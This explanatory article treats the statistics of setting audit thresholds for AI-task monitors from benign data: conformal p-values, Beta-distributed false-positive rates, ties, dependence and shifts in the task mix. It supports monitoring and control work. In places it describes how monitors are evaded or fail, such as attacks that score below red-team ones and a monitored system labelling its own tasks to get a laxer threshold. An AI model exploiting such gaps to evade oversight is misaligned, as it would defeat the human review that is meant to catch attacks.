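# Setting risk thresholds from benign data when the scores of attacks are unknown

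## What does it mean to set a risk threshold from benign data?

A risk threshold is a cut-off for deciding which of an AI system's tasks a person should check. An organisation that runs such a system on many thousands of tasks a day, such as writing code, handling customer requests or operating software, cannot have staff read all of them. It can instead run a monitor, a program (often itself a language model) that reads the record of each task and gives it a risk score, with higher scores for more suspicious tasks. Human reviewers audit the tasks that score above the threshold, and the rest pass. The purpose is to catch attacks, which are tasks where the AI system, or someone using it, deliberately does harm disguised as ordinary work.

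An operator with many scored attacks and benign tasks could set the threshold where it best separates the two. Usually, though, the operator has no scored attacks and must set the threshold from benign tasks alone, based on how many of them the reviewers have time to review.

### The procedure

If an operator's system handles 100,000 tasks a day and reviewers can examine 1,000 of them, the audit budget is 1,000 tasks a day, or 1% of the traffic. Because almost all of the traffic is benign, the operator aims to flag 1% of benign tasks.

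The operator collects a calibration set of 2,000 tasks that are believed to be benign and were not used to build the monitor. A monitor tends to give lower scores to the tasks it was tuned on than to new ones, so a threshold set from those tasks would be too low. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022) also split their data, training the scoring function on one part of a clean sample and keeping the other for calibration.

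The monitor scores the 2,000 calibration tasks. One per cent of 2,000 is 20, so the operator sets the threshold at the 20th-highest score, and in deployment every task that scores above it goes to audit. Suppose the calibration tasks and the new benign tasks are exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information, as when both are random draws from one source. Then a new benign score is equally likely to land in any of the 2,001 gaps around the sorted calibration scores, including the open gap at each end. Twenty of those gaps lie above the threshold, so the chance of flagging a new benign task is 20 in 2,001, just under 1%. Bates and colleagues express the same rule as a p-value, which is one plus the number of calibration tasks that look at least as suspicious as the new task, divided by 2,001. The new task is flagged if its p-value is 0.01 or less. The argument makes no assumption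 about the shape of the benign score distribution and uses no attack data.

Raw scores come in arbitrary units, perhaps 0 to 100. Rescaling them without changing their order leaves the same tasks above the threshold, so the example can use a convenient scale on which benign scores follow the standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). On this scale, one per cent of benign scores lie above 2.33, so the threshold is 2.33.

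A threshold fixes the expected rate of benign flags, but the daily count still varies by chance. If tasks are independent, the number of benign flags per day will average 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 31, so on roughly half of all days reviewers will get slightly more than they have time for. An operator with a hard limit on reviewing time would need to target a rate a little below 1%.

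### Error rates and the operating point

Such a rule can flag a benign task, which is a false positive (type I error), or let an attack through, which is a miss (type II error). The false-positive rate is the share of benign tasks that the rule flags. The detection rate is the share of attacks that it flags, and the miss rate is one minus the detection rate. A threshold's operating point is its false-positive rate together with its detection rate.

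To estimate the detection rate, the operator needs attacks, and usually substitutes red-team attacks for real ones. People or models produce these deliberately to test the monitor. A more elaborate form is the control evaluation, in which a model plays the attacker so that evaluators can measure the oversight around it. In the running example, the red-team attacks have normally distributed scores with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. The threshold of 2.33 is 0.67 standard deviations below the mean, so 75% of the attacks score above it. The operating point is a false-positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 75%.

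Lowering the threshold raises both rates, and plotting one rate against the other at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, the AUROC, which equals the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random benign task. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The example has an AUROC of 0.98 even though its threshold misses a quarter of all attacks, because the area also covers thresholds that no operator could use, such as those that would send half of the traffic to audit. The AUROC also doesn't determine the detection rate when 1% of benign tasks are flagged. Attack scores with mean 2.37 and standard deviation 0.5 give the same AUROC of 0.98 against these benign tasks, but the threshold of 2.33 catches 54% of them. With mean 4.74 and standard deviation 2, the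 AUROC is again 0.98, and the threshold catches 89%.

### Why the attack data are missing

Real attacks are rare. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes a small computer installation that writes a million audit records a day and has perhaps two attempted intrusions, each involving about ten records. That makes two in every 100,000 records. Axelsson assumed this figure and concedes that counts of real intrusions are hard to find. It also describes log entries on Unix machines, not tasks like those in the running example. If the same rate held for those tasks, two of the day's 100,000 would be attacks. A random sample of 2,000 tasks would then have a 96% chance of containing no attacks, and an operator who wanted a hundred real attacks would have to read about five million tasks.

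Reading the logs might not be enough either, because a successful attack leaves a record that looks like finished work. Unless somebody later traces a harm back to it, the attack stays in the logs as an ordinary task. A system that has only just gone into service may have no attacks to find. Normal use, however, produces thousands of benign tasks every hour.

Continued auditing would not reveal the miss rate, because reviewers audit only what scores above 2.33. At Axelsson's rate, and with 75% detection, they would find an attack in about one audit out of 670, or some 550 attacks a year. (Axelsson worried that a security officer facing such proportions would soon learn to ignore the alarms.) From these attacks, reviewers would learn how high the caught attacks score, but not what share of all attacks they miss.

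The operator also usually takes the "benign" calibration set from past traffic and assumes it contains no attacks. At two attacks in 100,000, this assumption does no harm. It could do some if attacks were more common than expected, because only the 20 highest scores determine the threshold. If five of the 2,000 tasks were undetected attacks, all with high scores, the threshold would rise to about 2.43 and detection of the red-team attacks would fall from 75% to about 72%.

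### The Neyman-Pearson formulation

The idea of fixing one error rate in advance and then doing as well as possible on the other goes back to Neyman and Pearson's 1933 paper, *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. They gave up on establishing whether a particular hypothesis is true and looked instead for a "rule of behaviour" that would keep errors rare in the long run, such as one that rejects true hypotheses no more than once in a hundred times. The 1% target is a rule of this kind. It limits how often reviewers will look at harmless work, but a flag does not establish that a task is an attack.

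In its modern form, as Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, set it out, the user picks a ceiling α for the error that has priority and seeks the classifier that makes the other error as small as possible. For a monitor this reads:

maximise P(flag | attack), subject to P(flag | benign) ≤ α.

Neyman and Pearson solved the problem for the case where both distributions are known. Let p₀ be the probability density of benign tasks and p₁ that of attacks. The rule that catches the most attacks at a false-positive rate of α flags a task when the ratio p₁/p₀ exceeds a constant c, chosen to give that rate. If a rival rule has the same false-positive rate, the tasks that only the first rule flags have the same total benign probability as the tasks that only the rival flags. The attack probability is more than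 c times the benign probability in the first group and at most c times in the second, so the rival catches no more attacks, and usually fewer.

The constraint in this formulation involves only p₀, which can be estimated from benign tasks alone. The quantity to be maximised involves p₁, which here would have to be the attack-time distribution, meaning the distribution of scores that real attacks will have in deployment. Neyman and Pearson observed that errors of the first kind are very easy to control, since one can simply shrink the rejection region. They drew four regions of quite different shapes that all had the same chance of a false rejection, and pointed out that the choice among them depends entirely on where the alternative lies.

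When a monitor produces a single score, it is easy to overlook that the attack scores are missing, because the operator can choose the best threshold without them. Lowering the threshold can never catch fewer attacks, so the best threshold is the lowest one that the ceiling on false alarms allows, here 2.33, whatever the attacks look like. But the operator still doesn't know what share of attacks this threshold will catch, which could be 75% or 7%, or whether flagging high scores is the right sort of rule.

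Two examples in the 1933 paper illustrate that last point. If the alternatives differ from the hypothesis only in having a higher mean, one rule is best against all of them. For the monitor, this means that no rule beats a plain threshold if attack scores are benign scores shifted upwards by any amount. If the spread can also vary, no single rule is best. Against attacks with mean 3 and standard deviation 2, the optimal rule would flag extremely low scores as well as high ones. Against attacks bunched tightly around 0, it would flag a narrow band in the middle of the benign scores. Particle physicists face the same limit when they search for particles that no theory has specified. *Anomaly Detection with Density Estimation* (2020) states that when the alternative is a whole family of possibilities, no classifier is most powerful against every member.

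The problem also affects how the monitor computes its scores. Novelty detectors commonly score an item by how improbable it would be among normal data. *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) showed that this amounts to assuming that novelties are spread evenly over the region that normal data occupy. When that assumption is false and the two overlap, such a detector can perform arbitrarily badly. The paper instead trains a classifier to distinguish known-normal data from unlabelled traffic that contains some novelties, which yields the right likelihood ratio without any labelled attacks. However, its bound on the lost detection grows in inverse proportion to the share of novelties in the traffic. With two attacks in 100,000 items, that share multiplies the bound by 50,000, so the method would need an enormous sample.

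Applying this framework to attacks is odd, because Tong and colleagues intend the ceiling for the more serious error. In their example of cancer diagnosis, it limits the share of patients whom the test wrongly declares healthy. In monitoring, the more serious error is surely the missed attack, but the ceiling goes on the false alarm rate because only benign data is available. An operator who wanted to cap the miss rate at 5% would need a calibration set of attacks.

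### From intrusion detection to language models

Computer security took up the benign-only approach early. Axelsson traces the field to a 1980 report by James P. Anderson, who proposed to find intruders using stolen accounts by searching audit records for activity at unusual hours or with abnormal frequency, volume or pattern. Later writers called this anomaly detection, as distinct from searching for behaviour defined in advance as forbidden. Axelsson wrote that setting a detection threshold optimally would require the distributions of the monitored features both in undisturbed operation and under attack, and the benign-only approach lacks the second.

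The same gap also exists for language models. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) try to detect customers who repeatedly query a hosted model to train a copy of it. They note that the defender typically has past benign traffic but no labelled attacks. Their detector scores windows of 1,500 queries, rather than single tasks as in the running example. The score measures how far the mix of queries in a window is from past benign traffic. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the distances between pairs of benign batches, which should give a false-positive rate of 5%.

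The measured false-positive rate on fresh benign windows was 0.3%. It was probably this low because the detector averages each new window's distance over 20 reference batches, while the threshold comes from single comparisons, which scatter more. Six older detectors that Liu and colleagues adapted to the same protocol had false-positive rates between 7.3% and 16.8%. Detection varied with the attack. With its threshold set by the same benign-only rule, the new detector caught every window made up entirely of extraction queries and 59% of windows in which they were 5% of the traffic.

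The 1% and the 75% in the running example could turn out to be wrong in similar ways. The 2,000 calibration tasks are a sample, and a different 2,000 would have put the threshold somewhat above or below 2.33 (sampling error). The mix of tasks may change after calibration, so that benign scores no longer follow the curve the operator used to set the threshold (benign drift). Real attacks may also score differently from the red team's (attack shift). If they score lower, the detection rate falls, but the benign data don't show it and the reviewers still receive their thousand tasks a day.

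## How precisely does a benign sample fix the false-positive rate?

If an operator sets the threshold at the 20th-highest of 2,000 benign scores, the chance of flagging a new benign task is 20 in 2,001, or about 1%. That figure is an average over all the calibration sets the operator could have drawn. The threshold from any one set may flag noticeably more or less than 1% of benign tasks. We assume for now that deployment traffic has the same distribution as the calibration traffic, so this sampling variation is the only source of error.

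### The Beta law

The threshold's true false-positive rate, R, is the share of all benign tasks, including future ones, that score above the threshold. To see how R varies from one calibration set to the next, we can replace each calibration score with its tail share, the share of all benign tasks that score higher. In the running example, a score of 2.33 has a tail share of 1%, and a score of 0 has one of 50%.

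If no two scores are equal, exactly 1% of benign tasks have a tail share below 1%, exactly 30% have one below 30%, and so on. The tail shares of random benign tasks are therefore uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of the score distribution. The k-th highest score has the k-th smallest tail share, and that tail share is the true false-positive rate of a threshold placed there. So R behaves like the k-th smallest of n independent uniform random numbers. For it to land at x, one of the n numbers must land at x, k−1 must fall below it and n−k above it, which gives the density

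f(x) = n! / [(k−1)! (n−k)!] · x^(k−1) · (1−x)^(n−k).

Across calibration sets, the true false-positive rate follows a Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution, with mean k/(n+1). With k = 20 and n = 2,000, the mean is 20/2,001, or about 1%, and the standard deviation is 0.22 percentage points. 95% of calibration sets give a true rate between about 0.6% and 1.5%. On 100,000 tasks a day, that range means about 610 to 1,480 benign flags, and reviewers have time for 1,000.

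The relative error in the false-positive rate is roughly 1/√k, where k is the number of calibration tasks that score at or above the threshold. With 20 such tasks, the relative error is 22%. If the operator wanted to flag only 0.1% of benign tasks, the threshold would be the second-highest of the same 2,000 scores, and the 95% range for the true false-positive rate would be 0.01% to 0.28%.

The daily variation of about 31 flags averages out over a month, but a threshold set too low by chance adds the same excess every day until someone changes it. This excess is easy to notice because almost all traffic is benign. If the threshold's true false-positive rate is 1.48%, reviewers will receive about 1,480 tasks on the first day, and the operator can raise the threshold. The error matters more where the operator has to commit to a rate in advance, or where the monitor handles too little traffic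 for the excess to show quickly.

### Guarantees on average and for the set actually held

The p-value rule for flagging tasks belongs to conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that derive guarantees from ranks alone. If a task x is benign and exchangeable with the calibration tasks, the probability that its p-value p(x) is t or less is at most t, for every t. That probability is over the draw of both the calibration set and x. Bates and colleagues call this marginal validity, and they doubt that it would satisfy a company that has bought one expensive data set and will run one detector on it. Such detectors keep to their false-positive rate on average across companies with different data sets, but any one company's detector may exceed it.

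To study the set actually held, they fix the calibration data D and define

FPR(α; D) = P( p(x) ≤ α | D ),

which follows a Beta(ℓ, n+1−ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (n+1)α rounded down. Bates and colleagues plot this for several sample sizes. With 100 calibration points and a 10% target, they find a real chance that the true rate exceeds 15% (the Beta law gives 5.5%). With 1,600 points, even exceeding 12% is very unlikely, at about 0.5%. At a 1% target, however, 1,600 points still leave a chance of about 3% that the true rate is above 1.5%.

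*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of the Beta distribution, while the distribution's tail determines how often an operator draws a bad calibration set. In the running example, the true rate exceeds 1% for 47% of calibration sets. More data would make the overshoot smaller but not much rarer. For a 10% target, Zwart's *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) reports a probability of overshooting between 37% and 48% for samples of 50 to 500, with the highest value at 500. An operator who aims to meet the target on average will exceed it about half the time.

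The scatter also appears in real data. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, separated genuine email from spam on eight random splits of one data set, aiming to reject 5% of the genuine email. The share actually rejected in the test data ranged from 3.7% to 6.9% and averaged 5.1%. Some of that spread comes from the limited size of the test sets, so the range somewhat overstates the calibration error.

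The same effect shows up as correlation between tasks. Because all tasks share one calibration set, their p-values are not independent, and Bates and colleagues show that the correlation between the p-values of any two benign tasks is 1/(n+2). In the running example this is only 1 in 2,002, but a day's 100,000 tasks form about five billion pairs. Together, these correlations raise the standard deviation of the daily flag count from 31 to about 225, counting the random draw of the calibration set as part of the uncertainty.

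### Leaving a margin

An operator who wants more than an average guarantee can use a higher threshold. The true rate exceeds 1% exactly when fewer than k of the calibration tasks come from the highest-scoring 1% of all benign tasks. The number that do is binomial, so

P(R > 1%) = P( Binomial(n, 0.01) ≤ k − 1 ).

With n = 2,000, the operator expects 20 calibration tasks to come from the top 1% of benign scores. If the threshold is the 20th-highest calibration score, the false-positive rate will exceed 1% whenever 19 or fewer tasks come from that top 1%, which has a 47% chance of happening. The chance of exceeding 1% falls to 6.5% with the 14th-highest score and 3.8% with the 13th-highest. To be 95% sure of staying under 1%, the operator must therefore use the 13th-highest score. Zwart's general rule is to use the least strict rank that meets the required confidence.

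A threshold at the 13th-highest score leaves a margin, but it flags only 13 in 2,001 benign tasks on average, or 0.65%, so about a third of the reviewers' time goes unused. Detection of the red-team attacks also falls from 75% to roughly 70%. Whether the margin is worthwhile depends on what happens when reviewers get more flagged tasks than they can handle. The 20th-highest score seems the better choice if reviewers can work late for a day while the operator adjusts the threshold, but the margin may be worth keeping if the system blocks customers' work until someone has reviewed it.

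Statisticians knew this calculation as tolerance limits long before conformal prediction. Tolerance limits contain a stated share of a population with a stated confidence. Vovk traces the sample-size problem to Samuel Wilks in 1941 and shows that the conformal result follows from what Henry Scheffé and John Tukey proved in 1945. His spam filter uses almost the same rule as the monitor. It rejects a message that scores above the k-th highest-scoring genuine email in the calibration set, where k is the tolerated error rate times n+1, rounded down.

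At low false-positive rates, the exact binomial calculation gives a much tighter bound than a popular shortcut that adds a fixed allowance to the target rate. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) uses the shortcut to set thresholds for a detector of unsafe language-model inputs from safe data alone. It bounds the true rate by q + √(log(2/δ)/(2m)), where q is the target, m the number of safe calibration points and δ the accepted chance of failure. For 2,000 points, a 1% target and 95% confidence, the allowance is 3 percentage points, so the bound is 4%. The exact calculation puts the 95% upper limit for the same threshold at about 1.4%. The shortcut's bound is correct but nearly useless at such low rates, because the allowance has to cover every threshold at once, including those near the middle of the distribution, where sampling error is largest.

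The exact calculation holds only if the operator picks the rank before looking at the scores. An operator who tries several thresholds and keeps the most convenient one needs a bound that holds for all of them at once. Bates and colleagues construct such bounds to stay tight at low rates. With 1,000 calibration points and 90% confidence, their bound for a nominal rate of 2.5% is 3.8%, compared with about 3.1% for a bound on that rank alone.

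They also tested the adjustment on real data, including a set of credit card transactions that contains frauds. There they aimed to keep the share of false alarms among flagged items at 20%. With ordinary conformal p-values, this share averaged 19% but exceeded 22.8% in the worst tenth of the random splits. The adjusted p-values lowered the latter figure to 20.2%, but they also reduced the share of frauds caught from 68% to 61%.

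### The smallest sample that can support a guarantee

The strictest threshold that a calibration set can supply is its highest score. It fails to keep the rate under α only if none of the n calibration tasks comes from the top α of benign tasks, and the probability of this is (1−α)^n. For 95% confidence it must be at most 0.05, which requires

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1−α).

The minimum number of benign tasks is 299 at α = 1% and 2,995 at α = 0.1%, or approximately 3/α. With fewer tasks, no choice of rank gives the guarantee, and Zwart's algorithm for choosing the rank reports that the request is infeasible.

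The 2,000 tasks in the running example are thus enough to guarantee a false-positive rate below 1%, but not below 0.1%. Even setting the threshold at the highest of the 2,000 scores would give only 86% confidence that the true rate is below 0.1%. At 95% confidence, the lowest rate this sample can guarantee is 0.15%. An operator whose reviewers could handle only 100 tasks a day would have to collect more benign tasks or fit a curve to the upper tail and extrapolate, which adds an assumption about the tail's shape.

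A sample larger than the minimum wastes less of the audit budget. With exactly 299 tasks, the threshold sits at the highest score and flags one benign task in 300 on average, which leaves two thirds of the budget unused as a safety margin. With 10,000 tasks, the operator can use the 84th-highest score and flag 0.84% on average, and with 100,000, a full day's traffic, about 0.95%. Scoring more benign tasks takes only computing time unless staff must first check that they are benign. For a busy system, sampling error is probably the easiest of the threshold's errors to reduce.

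### Tied scores

The Beta law assumes that no two tasks have the same score. Monitors built on language models often break this assumption because their prompts ask for a whole-number rating, such as one from 1 to 10. Suppose that 6 of the 2,000 calibration tasks get a 10 and 48 get a 9. The 20th-highest score is then 9, and no threshold gives a false-positive rate of 1%. If the operator flags only tasks that score above 9, about 0.3% of benign tasks go to audit. Flagging the 9s as well raises this to 2.7%, or 2,700 tasks a day.

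Flagging only scores strictly above the threshold keeps the guarantee, whereas also flagging scores equal to it would break it. The conformal p-value has the same effect as the strict rule because it counts calibration tasks that tie with the new task along with those that score higher. A task with a score of 9 therefore gets a p-value of 55/2,001, or 2.7%, and is not flagged. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that with ties the Beta distribution is no longer exact but is still a conservative bound. Either way, most of the audit budget goes unused.

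Random tie-breaking recovers the missing flags. Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, analyse the standard version, in which

p = (A + (E+1)·U) / (n+1),

where A is the number of calibration scores above the new task's score, E the number equal to it and U a random number between 0 and 1. For a task with a 9, A is 6 and E is 48, so p is at most 0.01 when U is below about 0.29. The monitor then flags every 10 and a random 29% of the 9s, which comes to 1% of benign tasks on average. Deng and Fu prove that this rate is exact even when many scores are equal.

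The random numbers must not depend on the scores. In a simulation with 19 calibration scores, Deng and Fu gave the most favourable draws to the highest-scoring of the tasks that shared a p-value, and the share of false alarms among flagged items rose from 2.5% to 31%. Randomisation also does not reduce the sampling error. In another of their simulations, one calibration set of 500 scores with a 5% target had a false-positive rate of 5.7% with or without randomisation.

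Reviewers may also find it hard to defend a rule that randomly audits one task with a score of 9 and passes another with the same score. The operator could avoid most of the difficulty by using a finer score, such as the average of several ratings of each task, provided that the monitor scores the calibration tasks in the same way.

### Dependent tasks

The Beta law also assumes that the calibration tasks are independent draws, but real tasks come in groups. One customer may submit fifty similar requests, or one script may produce a thousand, and if the monitor gives one of them a high score, it will probably give the others high scores too. Twenty high scores from a single script are therefore much weaker evidence about the upper tail than twenty from unrelated users.

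*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) describes a monitor of chat traffic that raised no false alarms in 960 windows of benign traffic. If the windows were independent, the 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate would be 1 − 0.05^(1/960), or 0.3%. But the windows came from only 24 weeks, and Khilar treats the week as the independent unit, which raises the limit to 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or about 12%. The larger figure is cautious because it assumes that further windows from the same week add no information. The right limit is presumably somewhere between the two, but the number of windows isn't enough to determine where.

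When tasks are partly dependent, a common approximation for the effective sample size divides the number of tasks by 1 + (m−1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks in each group and ρ is the correlation between whether one task in a group exceeds the threshold and whether another does. If the 2,000 calibration tasks came from 200 users with ten tasks each, and ρ were 0.2, the sample would be about as informative as 710 independent tasks with seven above the threshold, rather than 2,000 with twenty. The 95% range for the true rate would widen from 0.6–1.5% to roughly 0.4–1.9%. If all of a user's tasks scored alike, the sample would be equivalent to 200 independent tasks, fewer than the 299 required for any guarantee at 1%. The operator can avoid much of this loss of precision by taking one task from each of 2,000 users, though that sample would under-represent heavy users and need reweighting.

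The effect of dependence also varies with the traffic the guarantee is meant to cover. If an operator draws 2,000 tasks at random from one Tuesday's traffic, the tasks are independent draws from that day, and the Beta law correctly describes that day's false-positive rate. But for estimating the rate over the following months, the 2,000 tasks amount to a sample of one day. An operator who wants the rate to hold across weeks needs calibration tasks from many weeks, and should judge the sample size by the number of weeks as well as the number of tasks.

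Sampling error is often smaller than the error from applying a threshold to messages from a different source. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set several monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 benign messages from one public chat log. By the Beta law, the true rate on further messages from that log should lie between about 0.8% and 1.2%. On messages from a second public chat log, the same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6%, far more than sampling error can explain.

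## What happens to the threshold when the mix of tasks changes?

A monitor may flag more messages from one chat log than from another because people use the two services for different things. The same can happen within a single service over time. If customers start to assign more server maintenance and less programming, more tasks may score above the threshold, even though similar tasks score the same as they did a month earlier.

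### The mixture formula

The task mix is the set of shares that the different types of task have in the traffic. Let w_j be the share of type j and f_j the false-positive rate for that type alone. The overall false-positive rate is the sum over all types

FPR = Σ w_j · f_j.

In the running example, the AI system does three types of work. System administration has by far the highest false-positive rate, perhaps because routine maintenance includes deleting files and changing permissions, which an attack might also involve.

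| Task type | False-positive rate at 2.33 | Share at calibration | Flags a day | New share | Flags a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.4% | 70% | 280 | 55% | 220 |
| Data analysis | 1.2% | 25% | 300 | 25% | 300 |
| System administration | 8.4% | 5% | 420 | 20% | 1,680 |
| Total | | 100% | 1,000 | 100% | 2,200 |

At calibration, the overall rate at which benign tasks score above the threshold is 70% × 0.4% + 25% × 1.2% + 5% × 8.4% = 1.0%. With the new shares and the same monitor and threshold, the rate is 2.2%. That is 2,200 benign tasks a day, and reviewers have time for 1,000.

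The threshold still flags 75% of the red-team attacks, but reviewers see fewer of them. If reviewers pick 1,000 of the 2,200 flagged tasks at random, they see 45% of the flagged attacks, or about 34% of all attacks. If they start with the highest scores instead, they in effect raise the threshold.

Shifting traffic between two task types matters more when their flag rates are further apart. Moving one percentage point of the traffic from coding to system administration adds 80 flags a day, while moving it from coding to data analysis adds eight. The overall rate stays between 0.4% and 8.4% for any mix of these three types.

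Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, measured false-alarm rates by task for a guardrail on AI email agents. The guardrail flags a reply that repeats too much of the text the agent has retrieved, because the agent may be passing on an instruction planted in that text. Xiao tested it on 192 legitimate replies by the model GPT-6 Luna, 48 for each of four tasks. At its default threshold, the guardrail flagged none of the ordinary acknowledgements, 2 of the paraphrases, 31 of the replies that reused a template and 37 of those that quoted a record. Users had explicitly asked for the quotation or the reuse.

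The guardrail flagged 36% of the replies, but half of those replies were quotations or templates. In an office where 90% of replies were acknowledgements, 4% paraphrases, 4% quotations and 2% templates, the formula would give a flag rate of 4.5%. Xiao warns that the measured rates describe the constructed mixture, not real email.

### Changes of score within a type

The rate for a given type of task can change too. A new version of the AI system might write longer programs, and the monitor might then give ordinary coding tasks higher scores. If the coding rate rose from 0.4% to about 2.1% while the mix of tasks stayed the same, the overall rate would again be 2.2%.

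An operator who records the type of every task can tell these two cases apart. Writing w′ and f′ for the new values, the change in the overall rate is

FPR′ − FPR = Σ (w′_j − w_j) · f_j + Σ w′_j · (f′_j − f_j).

The first sum is the effect of the new shares, and the second is the effect of new scores within types. The operator can correct for new shares with the old calibration scores, but needs new calibration tasks once scores within a type have changed. The split between the two effects depends on how finely the operator divides tasks into types, since a rise in coding scores may come from a new mix of web pages and database scripts.

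Scores can also fall. Suppose a new version lowers every score by 0.5, for benign tasks and attacks alike. Only about 0.24% of benign tasks then exceed 2.33, and the detection rate for the red-team attacks drops from 75% to 57%. Reviewers get about 240 tasks a day instead of 1,000, and they are unlikely to report the drop as a problem. An unexpectedly short queue should therefore worry the operator at least as much as a long one. The AUROC would not reveal the problem, because it would stay at 0.98.

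This limits what one can learn from an experiment in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026). They monitored an AI agent that handled airline bookings to find runs in which it had failed without reporting an error. Their monitor measures how far the agent's internal activations lie from the average over successful reference runs. To imitate a changing agent, they made its word choices more random and collected 150 new runs. The AUROC was 0.818 for the original agent. For the changed agent, it was 0.793 with the old reference runs and 0.814 with new ones.

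Only 41 of the 150 runs were successful, so a difference this small could easily be chance. More random wording is also a much milder change than a new model. Naagarajan and Streif give no false-positive rate for the outdated reference, so the right threshold could have moved much further than the AUROC suggests. They state that the reference is not valid for a different agent, and that each deployment needs its own calibration and regular rechecks.

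### How far thresholds miss on new data

Email provides the clearest measurements. In *CyberCane*, Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026) set several phishing detectors to flag 1% of the legitimate mail in older public collections, then ran them on legitimate mail from a 2025 collection. With thresholds set on a 2002 collection, a detector based on word frequencies flagged 22.9% of the new legitimate mail, and one based on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) flagged 20.2%. Thresholds from two other old collections gave rates between 8.8% and 93.6%.

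A safety margin did not solve the problem. Hakim and colleagues also tried a threshold above the scores of all 409 legitimate emails in the 2002 validation set. By the Beta law, such a threshold should flag at most 0.7% of similar mail, with 95% confidence, but even the best of the trained detectors flagged 8.9% of the 2025 mail. The margin only accounts for sampling error, and the 2002 emails came from a different population than the 2025 mail.

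The detectors could still separate phishing from legitimate mail. The embedding detector's AUROC on the 2025 mail was 0.984, and it caught 66% of the phishing at a 1% false-positive rate when Hakim and colleagues chose the threshold using that mail's labels. As a check, they kept the source of the legitimate mail fixed and changed only the phishing, from human-written to machine-written, and no method flagged more than 1.2% of the legitimate mail.

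Which collection set the threshold made a large difference. When thresholds came from the varied 2025 collection, no method flagged more than 1% of the older mail on average. The older collections also differed from each other. With the better of two trained detectors, a threshold from general email flagged 0.3% of messages from a single academic mailing list, but a threshold from that list flagged 58.4% of the general email. A broad calibration set probably contains most of the kinds of messages found in a narrow deployment, including those that score high. But it also sets the threshold higher than the narrow deployment needs, so the detector catches fewer attacks.

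Hakim and colleagues' own detector scores an email mainly by its similarity to known phishing, so legitimate mail affects the threshold but not the scoring. It flagged 5.4% of the new legitimate mail with the 2002 threshold, about a quarter of the other detectors' rate, but 26.9% with the threshold from the academic list. It also requires known attacks, which the operator in the running example doesn't have.

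For AI agents, Xiao tested how well a threshold set only from benign data works on new requests. Xiao set the threshold just above the fourth-highest of 192 calibration scores, so that at most three calibration replies could exceed it. None did for either GPT-6 Luna or GPT-6.1 Sol, which means that the four highest scores were tied. Xiao then changed the request templates and the record formats but kept the same four tasks. The guardrail flagged 15 of 192 legitimate replies by Luna (7.8%) and 69 of 192 by Sol (36%). Because the templates and formats changed together, the test cannot separate their effects.

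Luna's result may be sampling error. The calibration replies came from only 24 templates, so, as with Khilar's 24 weeks, the true rate could be as high as 12%. Sol's result is far outside that range. With the stricter, calibrated threshold, the guardrail also caught only one of 19 Luna replies that relayed a planted instruction, compared with 11 at its default threshold.

In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) examined detectors that judge whether a described case breaks a regulation, using cases from 20 regulatory domains. Their own detector measures how far a language model's internal activations point from violating examples towards compliant ones. They found that with one fixed threshold across domains, the false-positive rate at 95% detection rose to between 77% and 94%. They therefore use the same measurement in every domain but set a separate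 threshold for each.

Poor ranking probably explains part of those figures. On data sources left out of its calibration, the detector had an average AUROC of 0.728. If scores were normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, a detector with that AUROC would have to flag 78% of compliant cases to catch 95% of violations, even with an ideal threshold.

### A threshold for each task type

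An operator can stop the task mix from affecting the overall false-positive rate by setting a separate threshold for each task type, chosen so that every type has the same false-positive rate. If every f_j is 1%, the formula gives an overall rate of 1% whatever the shares are, as long as the distribution of scores within each type stays the same.

In the running example, the 2,000 calibration tasks include about 1,400 coding tasks, 500 data-analysis tasks and 100 system-administration tasks. The thresholds would be the 14th-highest coding score, the fifth-highest data-analysis score and the highest system-administration score. The system-administration threshold depends on a single task, and the 95% range for its true false-positive rate is 0.03% to 3.6%. The 100 tasks are also fewer than the 299 needed for any guarantee at 1%. System administration now accounts for 20,000 tasks a day, so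 the range corresponds to between 5 and about 720 benign flags a day.

This shortage is easy to fix if the operator notices it. The system already does 5,000 system-administration tasks a day, and the sample contains only 100 because the operator drew tasks in proportion to traffic. Drawing 2,000 tasks of that type alone would narrow the range to the earlier 0.6% to 1.5%. It is harder to fix when the task type has just appeared, or when staff have to read each calibration task to confirm that it is benign.

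Equalizing false-positive rates across task types also raises the detection of attacks in some types and lowers it in others. Suppose that benign scores within each type are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and that attack scores have the same distribution whichever type the attacks imitate. Cutting the false-positive rate for system administration from 8.4% to 1% raises its threshold from 2.33 to 3.27, and detection of attacks among those tasks falls from 75% to 39%. The coding threshold drops to 2.0, and detection among coding tasks rises to 84%. This looks like a bad trade if system-administration tasks can do the most damage.

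The operator could instead reserve a fixed number of audits for each type, such as the original 420 a day for system administration. But when that traffic grows from 5,000 to 20,000 tasks, the share that 420 audits cover falls from 8.4% to 2.1%, and the threshold for the type has to rise. Separate thresholds keep the queue at a steady length, but they can't make up for a shortage of reviewers when ordinary work that looks suspicious becomes more common.

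Task types must also depend on something the monitored system doesn't control, such as which tools a task may use. If the system could label its own tasks, it could give an attack the label with the highest threshold.

### Reweighting the calibration set

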